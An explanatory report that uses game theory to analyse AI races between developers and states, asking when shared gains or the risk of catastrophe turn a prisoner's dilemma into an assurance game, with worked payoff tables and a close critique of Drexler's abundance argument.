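# How large gains from cooperation can turn an AI race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game

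## The payoffs that separate a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states try to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence, and each may cut safety work to gain time. Writers on AI policy often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. In an assurance game, each side would rather hold back than race, provided it expects the other to hold back too. The two games can differ only in whether a side gets a higher payoff from racing or from holding back when the other holds back, which depends on how much each side gains from mutual restraint.

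### Two developers and four payoffs

Picture two developers, companies or states, who each make one choice without seeing the other's. To restrain is to develop at a pace that keeps safety adequate, or to pause. To race is to develop as fast as possible at some cost to safety. Nobody can enforce a promise between them. Four outcomes are possible, and one developer's payoffs from them have standard names:

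- R (reward): both restrain.
- T (temptation): this developer races while the rival restrains.
- S (the "sucker's" payoff): this developer restrains while the rival races.
- P (punishment): both race.

A payoff is a single number for how much a developer values an outcome overall, including profit, security, reputation and the chance that something goes badly wrong. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume both developers have the same four payoffs.

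A choice is dominant if it gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. To find both, it is enough to compare the developer's payoffs R and T if the rival restrains, and S and P if the rival races.

### Five games

In each table below, the first number in a cell is the payoff to the developer who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

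Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the RAND Corporation, ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two partners in a robbery sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor will free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. From best to worst, each prisoner's outcomes are confessing alone (T), both staying silent (R), both confessing (P) and staying silent alone (S). Each therefore does better to confess whatever the other does, yet both then serve longer than if both had stayed silent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes an AI version of the dilemma to advocates of racing. In that version, sole control of artificial general intelligence (AI at least as able as the most competent humans at every cognitive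 task) would let one state dominate the rest, so each state wants to be the only one ahead and dreads being the only one behind.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer does better by racing, whether the other cooperates (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both developers prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 2.

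In an assurance game, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff, R, but racing is still the best reply to racing. An AI race fits this pattern when two developers each prefer a safe, shared success to a risky solo win but fear being the only one to hold back.

| Assurance game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game's other name, the stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can take a deer only if every man stays at his post, but a man who sees a hare pass within reach will run after it. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, notes that Rousseau left much unspecified, including how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer and whether two hunters might both chase the hare. The modern game assumes that nobody can catch a deer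 alone, anyone can catch a hare, and a share of the deer is worth more than a hare. The structure is the same whether T is above, below or equal to P, as long as both lie between R and S.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The payoffs rank T, R, S, P from best to worst, so a collision (P) is worse than being the only one to swerve (S). *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, uses chicken to model brinkmanship. In an AI race with these payoffs, each developer presses on in the hope that the other will back down, and if neither does, the result is a disaster worse than losing the race.

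| Chicken | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Race | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, each side's best reply is to do the opposite of what its rival does. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one side races while the other gives way.

In Deadlock, the payoffs rank T, P, R, S, so both developers prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. This would describe two companies that see safety work as pure delay. The numbers in the next table are the single-round payoffs from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

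| Deadlock | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Race | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The same experiment also shows how much the game's label depends on what the payoffs include. Over a whole race, two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 each. Two players who always choose the unsafe option expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding the disaster that unsafe choices make more likely. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, the safe pair does better, and the game changes from a deadlock to a social dilemma.

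In a harmony game, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Two developers would face this game if customers avoided unsafe systems so firmly that careful work paid off even for the developer who finished second.

| Harmony | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Race | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Oye (1985) draws a parallel from trade in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay on relations between states. A convinced free-trader thinks his country does best by keeping its borders open to trade even if every other country closes theirs, so a world of free-traders would need no trade treaties.

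### What changes when R rises above T

The tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in R, which is 3 in the first and 5 in the second. When R is 3, a developer facing a restrained rival gains by racing, because T is 4. When R is 4, racing is no better than restraint against a restrained rival but is still better against a rival that races, so the dilemma survives in a weak form. When R is above 4, a developer that expects restraint does best to restrain itself, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

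It is still an equilibrium for both developers to race. A developer whose rival races compares S with P, which are 0 and 2, so racing remains the best reply however large R is. Only a change in S or P could remove this equilibrium. If S rose above P while R stayed above T, the game would be a harmony game.

Since the first comparison depends only on the gap between R and T, lowering T works as well as raising R. Oye credits this idea to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how prisoner's dilemmas between states may turn into stag hunts when the gains from mutual cooperation grow relative to the gains from exploitation. Repetition can have the same effect. Skyrms takes a dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gives it a 60% chance of another round each time. A player who cooperates until betrayed then expects a total of 5 against another of the same kind, while a constant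 defector expects 4.5 against such a player. This makes the repeated game an assurance game, but Skyrms adds that a problem of cooperation remains, because two constant defectors still have no reason to change.

### The trust threshold

With two equilibria available, the right choice depends on what a developer expects. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival restraining. Restraint then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is better when

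p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is what a developer gains by restraining alongside a restrained rival, weighted by the chance of having one. The right side is what it loses by restraining against a racer, weighted by that chance. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, p*:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

If R = 10, T = 2, S = 0 and P = 1, the threshold is 1 / (8 + 1), or 1/9. A developer should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is more than about 11%. At exactly 1/9, both choices have an expected payoff of 10/9.

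Other assurance games require much more confidence that the other side will cooperate. In the table above, with R at 5, the threshold is 2/3. In a hunt Skyrms uses, a share of the deer is worth 4, a hare 3 and returning empty-handed 0, so the threshold is 3/4. A hunter who thinks his partner equally likely to hunt either animal should chase the hare, which is why theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is still the best outcome for everyone in all three assurance games. The ranking of the payoffs determines which game the developers are in, but how much trust they need depends on the sizes of the gaps between payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to take only the order of their numbers seriously, so those numbers can be used to identify the game but not to calculate a threshold.

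The formula holds only for assurance games. In a prisoner's dilemma, R − T is negative, so the left side of the inequality can never exceed the right, and a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would show restraint. Trust has the opposite effect in chicken than in an assurance game. The more a developer expects its rival to show restraint, the more it gains by racing, so with the numbers in the chicken table, it should show restraint only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to do so.

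### Five ways to make restraint more attractive

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used the same inequality to ask when competing AI companies would keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety. They wrote a, b, c and d for what are here R, S, T and P, and drew out five factors that favour cooperation:

- High trust: a larger p.
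- Shared upside: a larger R.
- Low exposure: a larger S, so that restraining alone costs less.
- Low advantage: a smaller T.
- Shared downside: a smaller P, so that a mutual race is worse for both.

One of their footnotes restates the list with two signs reversed, so that the incentive to cooperate grows as c (T) rises and as b (S) falls. Their inequality implies the opposite, because c adds to the expected payoff of defecting and b adds to that of cooperating. The list in their main text agrees with the inequality, so they seem to have swapped the two letters in the footnote by mistake.

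The idea is older than the AI debate. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, named the same four payoffs and the same role for expectations when he asked what makes cooperation between armed states more likely. Neither list settles how much each factor is worth, but the formula does. Starting again from R = 10, T = 2, S = 0 and P = 1, where the threshold is 11.1%, a shift of half a unit in each payoff has these effects:

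| Factor | Change | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | R from 10 to 10.5 | 10.5% |
| Low advantage | T from 2 to 1.5 | 10.5% |
| Low exposure | S from 0 to 0.5 | 5.9% |
| Shared downside | P from 1 to 0.5 | 5.9% |

When mutual restraint is already worth far more than winning alone, raising its value further does little to lower the threshold. Reducing the loss to a developer that restrains alone does much more. If being left behind were worth −7 instead of 0, the threshold would jump to 50% with R still at 10. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day. He may well go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

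Askell and colleagues observe that customers lower T and P when they pay less for unsafe products, and raise R and S when they pay more for safe ones. Fines for neglecting safety also lower T and P. But a close contest raises T, because a small lead gained by cutting corners is then worth more.

Trust belongs in a separate class because it changes only the developer's estimate of what the rival will do, not the payoffs. Payoffs and trust still affect each other. If a rival's R goes up, the rival has more reason to restrain, and a developer that knows this should raise its p. Askell and colleagues expect such effects to reinforce themselves whether trust is rising or falling, so a visible loss of trust on one side gives the other reason to trust less. They also note that in chicken, more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate.

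If a mutual race becomes so dangerous that P falls below S, the game changes. When R is above T, the assurance game becomes harmony, in which neither side has reason to race. When T is above R, the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken, in which each side does better to restrain if the other races and to race if the other restrains. Published models of AI races often add a risk of catastrophe to the payoffs, and whether that helps cooperation depends partly on which payoffs the risk lowers.

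### Why the label matters

In a prisoner's dilemma, information about the rival is not enough to produce cooperation, because a developer gains by racing even when it knows its rival will hold back. Either the payoffs must change, through fines, liability or an agreement backed by penalties, or the developers must interact often enough for the threat of retaliation to deter racing. In an assurance game, good evidence that the rival will hold back is enough, so inspections and open communication can secure cooperation without penalties.

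The two games play out differently when one developer chooses first and the other sees the choice. In an assurance game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rational players should then have no trouble cooperating. The second answers restraint with restraint because R exceeds T, and the first, foreseeing this, restrains. In a prisoner's dilemma, the second would answer restraint with racing, so the first races as well. Askell and colleagues write that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. A policymaker unsure which game is being played could therefore reason that penalties are the safer tool. But penalties are harder to put in place, and harder to apply when, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, safety investment comes in degrees and a company may fall short without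 intending to.

Observers cannot tell which game developers are in just by watching them race. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and deadlock, but only in the first two would all developers be better off cooperating. Oye relays a warning that students of conflict should consider deadlock before asking why a mutual interest went unrealized. Verbal descriptions of a risk do not identify the game either. Cobben and colleagues had a language model sort 604 AI risks that involve several strategic actors, and it matched each risk to an average of three out of six standard games. They had told the model to be inclusive, so the figure is rough, but a description of a race can clearly fit more than one ranking of the outcomes.

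Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how each side values mutual restraint compared with winning alone. Analysts can miss this if they never ask how much each side values mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway toward the Persian–Afghan border before Russia did. Its author concluded that Britain should build. He weighed the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built, but did not mention the case in which neither did.

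## The argument that abundance makes sharing better than winning

If advanced AI made both sides of a race vastly richer, a fair share of the new wealth might be worth almost as much as nearly all of it. The engineer Eric Drexler (2018) used this idea to argue for cooperation in his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title combines "utopia" with "Pareto-preferred", the economists' term for an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. He argues that abundance brings R, the value of mutual restraint, close to T, the value of racing alone, and that the risks of racing then push T below R.

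### The four premises

Drexler set out the reasoning again in a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but a party that takes 90% of the new total leaves its rival with less than a third of what it had. If the stock grows a thousandfold, a party that takes 90% leaves its rival 200 times richer than before.

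The argument depends on four premises: AI can multiply resources about a thousandfold, extra wealth matters less to those who already have more, an attempt to take a dominant share may provoke a conflict and fail, and leaders understand all this before they have to choose.

### A worked example

This example is this report's own, not Drexler's. Two sides each hold half of the world's wealth, and each values wealth by its base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth one point. Each side's current position counts as zero. Each side can either restrain itself, which means accepting an equal share of whatever AI produces, or race, which means trying to take 90% of it from a rival that restrains itself.

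Suppose two sides start with equal wealth, total wealth grows a thousandfold, and utility is the base-10 logarithm of wealth relative to today. An equal split gives each side 1,000 times its current wealth, for a utility of 3.00. A side that takes 90% has 1,800 times its current wealth, for a utility of 3.26, which is 0.26 more than it would get from sharing equally.

If total wealth grows by only half, an equal share is worth 0.18 and a 90% share 0.43. Before rounding, the difference is still 0.255, the logarithm of 1.8, because a 90% share is 1.8 times an equal share whatever the total. T therefore stays above R however rich the two sides become, so under this utility function abundance alone never turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The ranking is the same under any other utility function in which more wealth is always better.

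Growth does change how much a side loses if its grab fails. Let G be the factor by which total wealth grows, s the share that a successful grab secures, and q the chance that the grab fails and leaves the side with what it has today. Sharing is worth log G, a successful grab log(2sG) and a failed grab zero. Sharing is better when

log G > (1 − q) log(2sG).

Because log(2sG) equals log(2s) + log G, this becomes

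q > log(2s) / (log(2s) + log G).

With s at 90%, sharing is better than trying to win once the chance of failure passes 59% for a 1.5-fold expansion, but only 8% for a thousandfold one. The threshold falls because growth increases the denominator of the fraction, which is the difference between success and failure, without changing the numerator, which is what a side gains by winning instead of sharing. With no growth, the fraction would equal 1, because a side would lose nothing by trying to win and failing, so each side might as well try.

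So R can exceed T once T includes the chance of failure, and abundance lowers the chance of failure needed for this. But abundance has this effect only if a side that fails loses its share of the growth. If it still gets 10% of the enlarged total, G cancels out of the formula, and the threshold is 27% whether wealth grows by half or a thousandfold. If failure instead means a war that destroys nine tenths of what the side holds today, the threshold is 18% for the small expansion and 6% for the large one. The prospect of such a war would be a strong reason to share even without great abundance.

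### Drexler's payoffs for an arms race

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler put illustrative numbers, with question marks, on a contest between great powers. Each power seeks either cooperation (here, restraining) or domination (racing).

| Drexler's payoffs | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| Race | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler writes that informed, rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other, but his numbers do not quite support this. A state that is confident its rival will hold back gets 100 by racing and 95 by holding back, so it does better by racing. If a mutual race is equally likely to end in a gain or a loss of 100, its average payoff is zero, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

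The argument holds if a bid for domination carries even a small risk of failure. If a bid against a restrained rival has a chance q of ending in a loss of 100, its expected value is 100 − 200q, which falls below the 95 from mutual restraint once q passes 2.5%. The game is then an assurance game, although a state might still need a good deal of trust before it restrained itself.

The five-point gap between T and R may be too small. Drexler derives it from material welfare and concedes in a footnote that it may undervalue the satisfaction of defeating an adversary or reclaiming national territory held sacred. A leader who valued these highly would put T much further above R.

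### How much growth the argument needs

Drexler's 2024 essay compares a thousandfold expansion of the world economy with its typical growth of about 3.5% a year. At that rate, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by 50% and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Drexler thinks AI could bring thousandfold growth within the period leaders consider when making decisions, which has never happened before.

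Other estimates of what AI could do for growth differ enormously. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) calculates that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of output would pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. Growth on that scale would take about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, but the paper cites the economist Robin Hanson, who expects doublings every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

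Technical progress alone would raise incomes by far less than a thousandfold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a period in which AI speeds up its own development and fits a century of progress into a much shorter time. They estimate that technology has added about 1% a year to average incomes, which multiplies incomes by 2.7 over a century. (They call this 270% growth, but it is 170%.) Anything close to a thousandfold increase would have to come from the abundant AI and robot labour they also foresee, perhaps thousands of assistants per person.

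Physical limits may hold growth back. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that analysis, design and other knowledge work will become cheap while land, energy, physical resources and human time stay scarce. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report a similar doubt from sceptics, who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

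The argument depends less on thousandfold growth than the dispute over that premise suggests. In the worked example, the threshold falls from 59% to 37% if wealth grows 2.7 times, to 20% if it grows tenfold, and to 12% if it grows 64 times. Most of the fall therefore comes with the first tenfold growth. But if AI delivered only the century of technical progress, without the machine labour, a side that put its chance of a successful grab above 63% would still do better to attempt it.

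### Whether extra wealth matters less and less

Some evidence supports the second premise, most of it about individuals. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) collects studies showing that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and others showing that wealthy nations gain very little well-being by using more resources. A party that barely benefits from a resource loses little by trading it or giving it away.

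Economists measure how quickly the value of extra wealth falls by an index of relative risk aversion. The index is 0 for someone to whom twice as much is always twice as good, and 1 for logarithmic utility. United States guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, assume 1.4. The worked example depends heavily on the index, as these thresholds show. Sharing is better if the chance that a 90% grab fails is above the threshold.

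| Growth in total wealth | Index 0 (linear) | Index 1 (logarithmic) | Index 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 71% | 59% | 54% |
| 10-fold | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| 1,000-fold | 44% | 8% | 1% |

An obvious objection to Drexler is that abundance also enlarges the winner's prize. The objection succeeds for a side with linear values. If today's total is one unit, getting 90% instead of 50% is worth an extra 0.6 units after a 1.5-fold expansion and an extra 400 after a thousandfold one. The threshold never drops below 44%, however large the total becomes. With logarithmic values, the prize for winning stays constant, and with an index of 1.4 it shrinks by more than 90% between the top row and the bottom.

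Drexler doubts that the logarithm describes how people would see the choice. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario, this person can stay at that level or go up to $200,000. In the other, the person's resources will rise to either $100 million or $200 million. Logarithmic utility makes the two differences equal, yet most people would care far more about the first difference. Drexler takes this to mean that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone views it, and that no fixed utility function therefore works across such vast differences in wealth.

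His example does not require such a strong conclusion. With an index of 1.4, doubling a fortune that is already a thousand times larger is worth only about a sixteenth as much as doubling today's income, even though the function stays the same. The footnote does establish that Drexler's claim about a shrinking prize needs values that flatten faster than the logarithm. The American guideline supports this faster flattening, but the studies of life satisfaction support the logarithm.

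The footnote adds the condition that decision-makers must in effect face one decision that spans the whole expansion. Growth may instead come in stages, with a new choice at each. Seventeen successive expansions of 50% would multiply the total almost a thousandfold, but a leader who never looked beyond the next stage would face the 59% threshold every time. A leader who looked further ahead would also consider the later growth that a failed grab would put at risk.

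### Goals that more wealth cannot satisfy

Bostrom and his co-authors focus on goals that a limited amount of resources can fulfil, which they call resource-satiable. A sufficiently rich state could give everyone an excellent quality of life for 0.1% of its output. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% might then matter little, they argue, as long as it gave something. In the worked example, 0.1% of the total after a thousandfold expansion is twice what the losing side holds today. This gives each side less to fear from losing but no reason to stop trying to win.

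Some goals have no such ceiling. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), records his view that diminishing returns should make it easier to agree on an equitable outcome, but also his worry that returns may diminish less in future. People today run out of time to enjoy what they buy, but future resources might give them more time. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the same problem for a world after superintelligence. It suggests that once groups have met their easily satisfied wants, they may value further resources linearly, which leaves less room for trades that benefit everyone.

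Even linear values leave some room for agreement if both sides want some of the same things. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, each person values a private good a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values. If pooling everyone's resources gives each person a million times as much of the common good, each gains a thousandfold. The gain depends heavily on how many parties pool their resources. Two equal rivals would just double the common good, so pooling benefits each of them only if it values the common good more than half as much as its private aims.

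Status and power pose a harder problem, since growth may not increase their supply. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) revives the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of goods that are scarce because their supply is fixed or nearly so. First place among the world's powers fits that description. If a side cares only about its share of the total, growth doesn't affect its choice. A failed grab that returned it to its present half would leave it no worse off than equal sharing, so it would have no reason to hold back.

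Drexler acknowledges that the value people place on power over others remains a problem for his argument. His two essays also treat the losing side differently. In the first, the victim of a 90% grab can end up far richer than it began, whereas in the second essay's arms race the loser suffers a catastrophe worth −100. The difference makes sense only if the winner can use its wealth to threaten or rule the loser. In the 2024 essay, Drexler answers that a stable defence is possible even between parties of very unequal wealth, but he defers the demonstration and says the topic needs more work.

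Power may have diminishing returns as well. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is plausible for most people, but it may not be true of the leaders who decide whether to race, since they have already sought power over many others.

### Whether a grab would fail

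Drexler said in his talk that "greed brings risk" and concluded that, given this risk, the gains from trying to take everything are negative. He did not estimate the risk. In the worked example, an 8% chance of failure is enough to make trying to take everything worse than sharing a thousandfold expansion. The attempt would be worse than a side's current position only if failure left that side with less than it has now.

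There are reasons to expect rivals to resist. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, says states would see a rival's project as an existential threat that required military intervention. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the power shifts that follow, as a cause of war. A state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might strike early in a crisis even if its fear was unjustified. A side that raced might also lose control of its own AI, and both sides could then lose everything.

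But a growing state can still fear a rival that is growing faster. An agreement that made both sides much richer, but at different rates, could therefore provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

A grab could also fail but leave the racer with its part of the growth. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, or that spies would soon erase any lead. Such failures would make racing less attractive, but if a failed racer still got a tenth of the enlarged total, the threshold would be the 27% that applies at every level of growth, well above 8%.

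A successful grab might involve no fighting. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* puts the possible gain in energy at a billionfold. Materials that are scarce here are also abundant on asteroids and other planets. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the first country or company to claim these resources could come to dominate the others without military action, and without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Rivals might be slow to resist because they would have lost nothing they already owned.

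This is the most serious difficulty for the third premise, because the technology that creates the abundance may also make it safer to seize. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend rules for space that would make an exclusive grab a clear violation of international law, so other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. Such rules would raise q in the formula.

### Whether a promised share can be trusted

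Each side must also believe that it will receive its share. Suppose one side promises to share a thousandfold expansion, and the other will keep only what it has today if that promise is broken. If a grab has a 70% chance of success, sharing is better only if the promise is at least 76% likely to be kept. As wealth grows, the two percentages move closer together, because a broken promise forfeits the growth just as a failed grab does. With enough abundance, a side does best to choose whichever option it thinks is more likely to succeed.

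The shares need not be equal. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik expects a compromise to reflect each side's chance of winning if the two fought until one took everything. Growth makes an unequal division easier to accept. A side that holds half of today's wealth would refuse 20% of a total that had grown by half, since it would end up poorer. If the total grew a thousandfold, 20% would make it 400 times richer, and it would do better to accept than to try for 90% if the attempt had more than a 20% chance of failing. Drexler likewise says that what matters is some reasonable division of the gains.

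Several authors conclude that rivals should agree to share the gains before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. This assumes diminishing returns, since a side with linear values would be indifferent between the two. Bostrom and colleagues compare such an agreement to insurance.

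MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that once one party has won, it will no longer have an incentive to share. In the worked example, the chance of failure drops to zero after a successful grab, leaving only the 0.26 advantage of keeping 90%. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* doubted for this reason that a leader would ever share with competitors, and saw hope only in collaboration so early and so closely intertwined that no party could win by cheating.

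AI may help make the promises binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to allow agreements neither party can later escape, and Drexler relies on it for better verification and for weapons that can defend but not attack. But both proposals depend on advanced AI, and the rivals would need to trust each other while still developing it.

### Whether leaders would see it in time

In his 2018 talk, Drexler acknowledged that this idea was still outside the range of policies that serious people would discuss. He expected visible progress in AI to eventually give leaders "a hard shove", and he urged researchers to prepare draft agreements and plans that leaders could use when their old assumptions failed.

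*Coercive Cooperation* explains why this push towards cooperation might not be enough. Leaders may think mutual security is technically impossible and so not consider mutual restraint, as the British memorandum of 1903 did not consider the case in which neither side built a railway. Because no state will accept subordination, a mutual race then looks like the only realistic outcome. Even leaders who recognised the alternative would have to overcome distrust and military institutions organised around winning.

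Drexler therefore proposes that whichever side understands the gains first should press the other to cooperate. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise of punishment that may also hurt the side that carries it out, whereas a warning describes what will follow from the situation anyway. Warnings about the dangers of an unlimited arms race are credible without such a promise.

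Events in the United States up to autumn 2026 give the fourth premise little support. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Drexler could reply that the push works only if governments have laid the groundwork, and that few have.

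Better foresight would not necessarily favour sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that leaders who knew what was coming might care more about enlarging the total than about their share of it, but those leaders would also know how much a winner could take. A leader who expected a thousandfold expansion and an almost certain victory would still have reason to race. The case for sharing also requires leaders to believe that an attempt to win could fail and leave their country without its share of the growth.

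## How the danger of losing control changes the game

Drexler's argument for sharing relies on the chance that an attempt to take everything will fail. But even a side that wins the race to advanced AI may lose control of its own system if it has not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. This danger lowers T, the payoff from racing alone, and can bring it below R, the payoff from mutual restraint, even if R stays the same.

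Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer. She admits that this is hard to convey when companies say they are racing and are visibly hurrying. But as the first section explained, we can't tell from their hurry whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

### A shared cost of racing

The RAND Corporation report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The winner receives A and the other country receives B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either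 accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

In the notation used so far, the payoffs are:

- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c

Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), which we call v, the value of speed. If v is greater than c, T is greater than R and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than v, R is greater than T and they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

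Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning. The value of speed is then 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| Shared cost c | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 20 | Assurance game |

The trust threshold p* is v/c here, because R − T equals c − v and P − S equals v. When c is 40, a country should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so. When c is 20, just above the point where the game becomes an assurance game, the likelihood must be above 80%.

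However large c becomes, racing remains the best reply to racing, because a country whose rival races bears c whether or not it races too. This follows from the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues say later work could change. If a second racer adds a loss e, then P − S is v − e, and restraint becomes the better reply to racing once e exceeds v. The game is then harmony if c is above v, and chicken if c is below it.

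The model gives a second reason to doubt that abundance is enough by itself. Suppose AGI makes both countries better off by another 1,000, whoever builds it. A rises to 1,100 and B to 1,020, but the difference between them is still 80, and the switch still means a loss of 16. So a country that expects to prosper even if it comes second has as much reason as before to try to come first.

This changes if the cost grows with what the countries could lose. Abraham and colleagues treat c as independent of A and B, and acknowledge that linking them could alter the result. Suppose a race has a chance m of leaving both countries with nothing. With the original payoffs, restraint beats racing alone once m passes 16/76, or 21%. With the extra 1,000, the threshold falls to 16/1,076, or about 1.5%. Wealth that both sides would get anyway makes them cautious only if the race puts that wealth at risk.

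### The chance of catastrophe at which the game changes

In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI. Now suppose that if both sides restrain themselves, nobody builds it, and each stays at its present position, which counts as zero. A side that races alone is certain to win the race. Winning safely is worth W, a catastrophe costs D, and m is again the chance of catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth

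T = (1 − m)W − mD,

which is below zero, the value of mutual restraint, when

m > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game when the chance of catastrophe reaches 50%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Someone can therefore believe that a race will probably end well and still consider it an assurance game.

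This formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, because neither side loses if both hold back. That does matter in the RAND model, because a country there can come second even if both show restraint, and a lower B raises the value of speed. Even here, the fear of losing affects how much trust restraint requires. Suppose W = 1, D = 9, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each side has an even chance of winning if both race. If losing without a catastrophe is worth −1, the trust threshold is 44%. If it is worth −9, as bad as the catastrophe, the threshold is 80%. So a government that fears domination may be in an assurance game and still have good reason to race.

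Mutual restraint need not leave the sides where they are. They might develop AI slowly and share what it produces. If this is worth r to each side, the switch comes at

m > (W − r)/(W + D).

The formula combines the arguments from abundance and danger, since a larger r shrinks the numerator and a larger D increases the denominator. With W = 1 and D = 9, the switch happens at 10% when r is zero, 5% when r is 0.5, and 0.5% when r is 0.95. Drexler's numbers for an arms race are a special case, for which the formula gives the same 2.5% as before.

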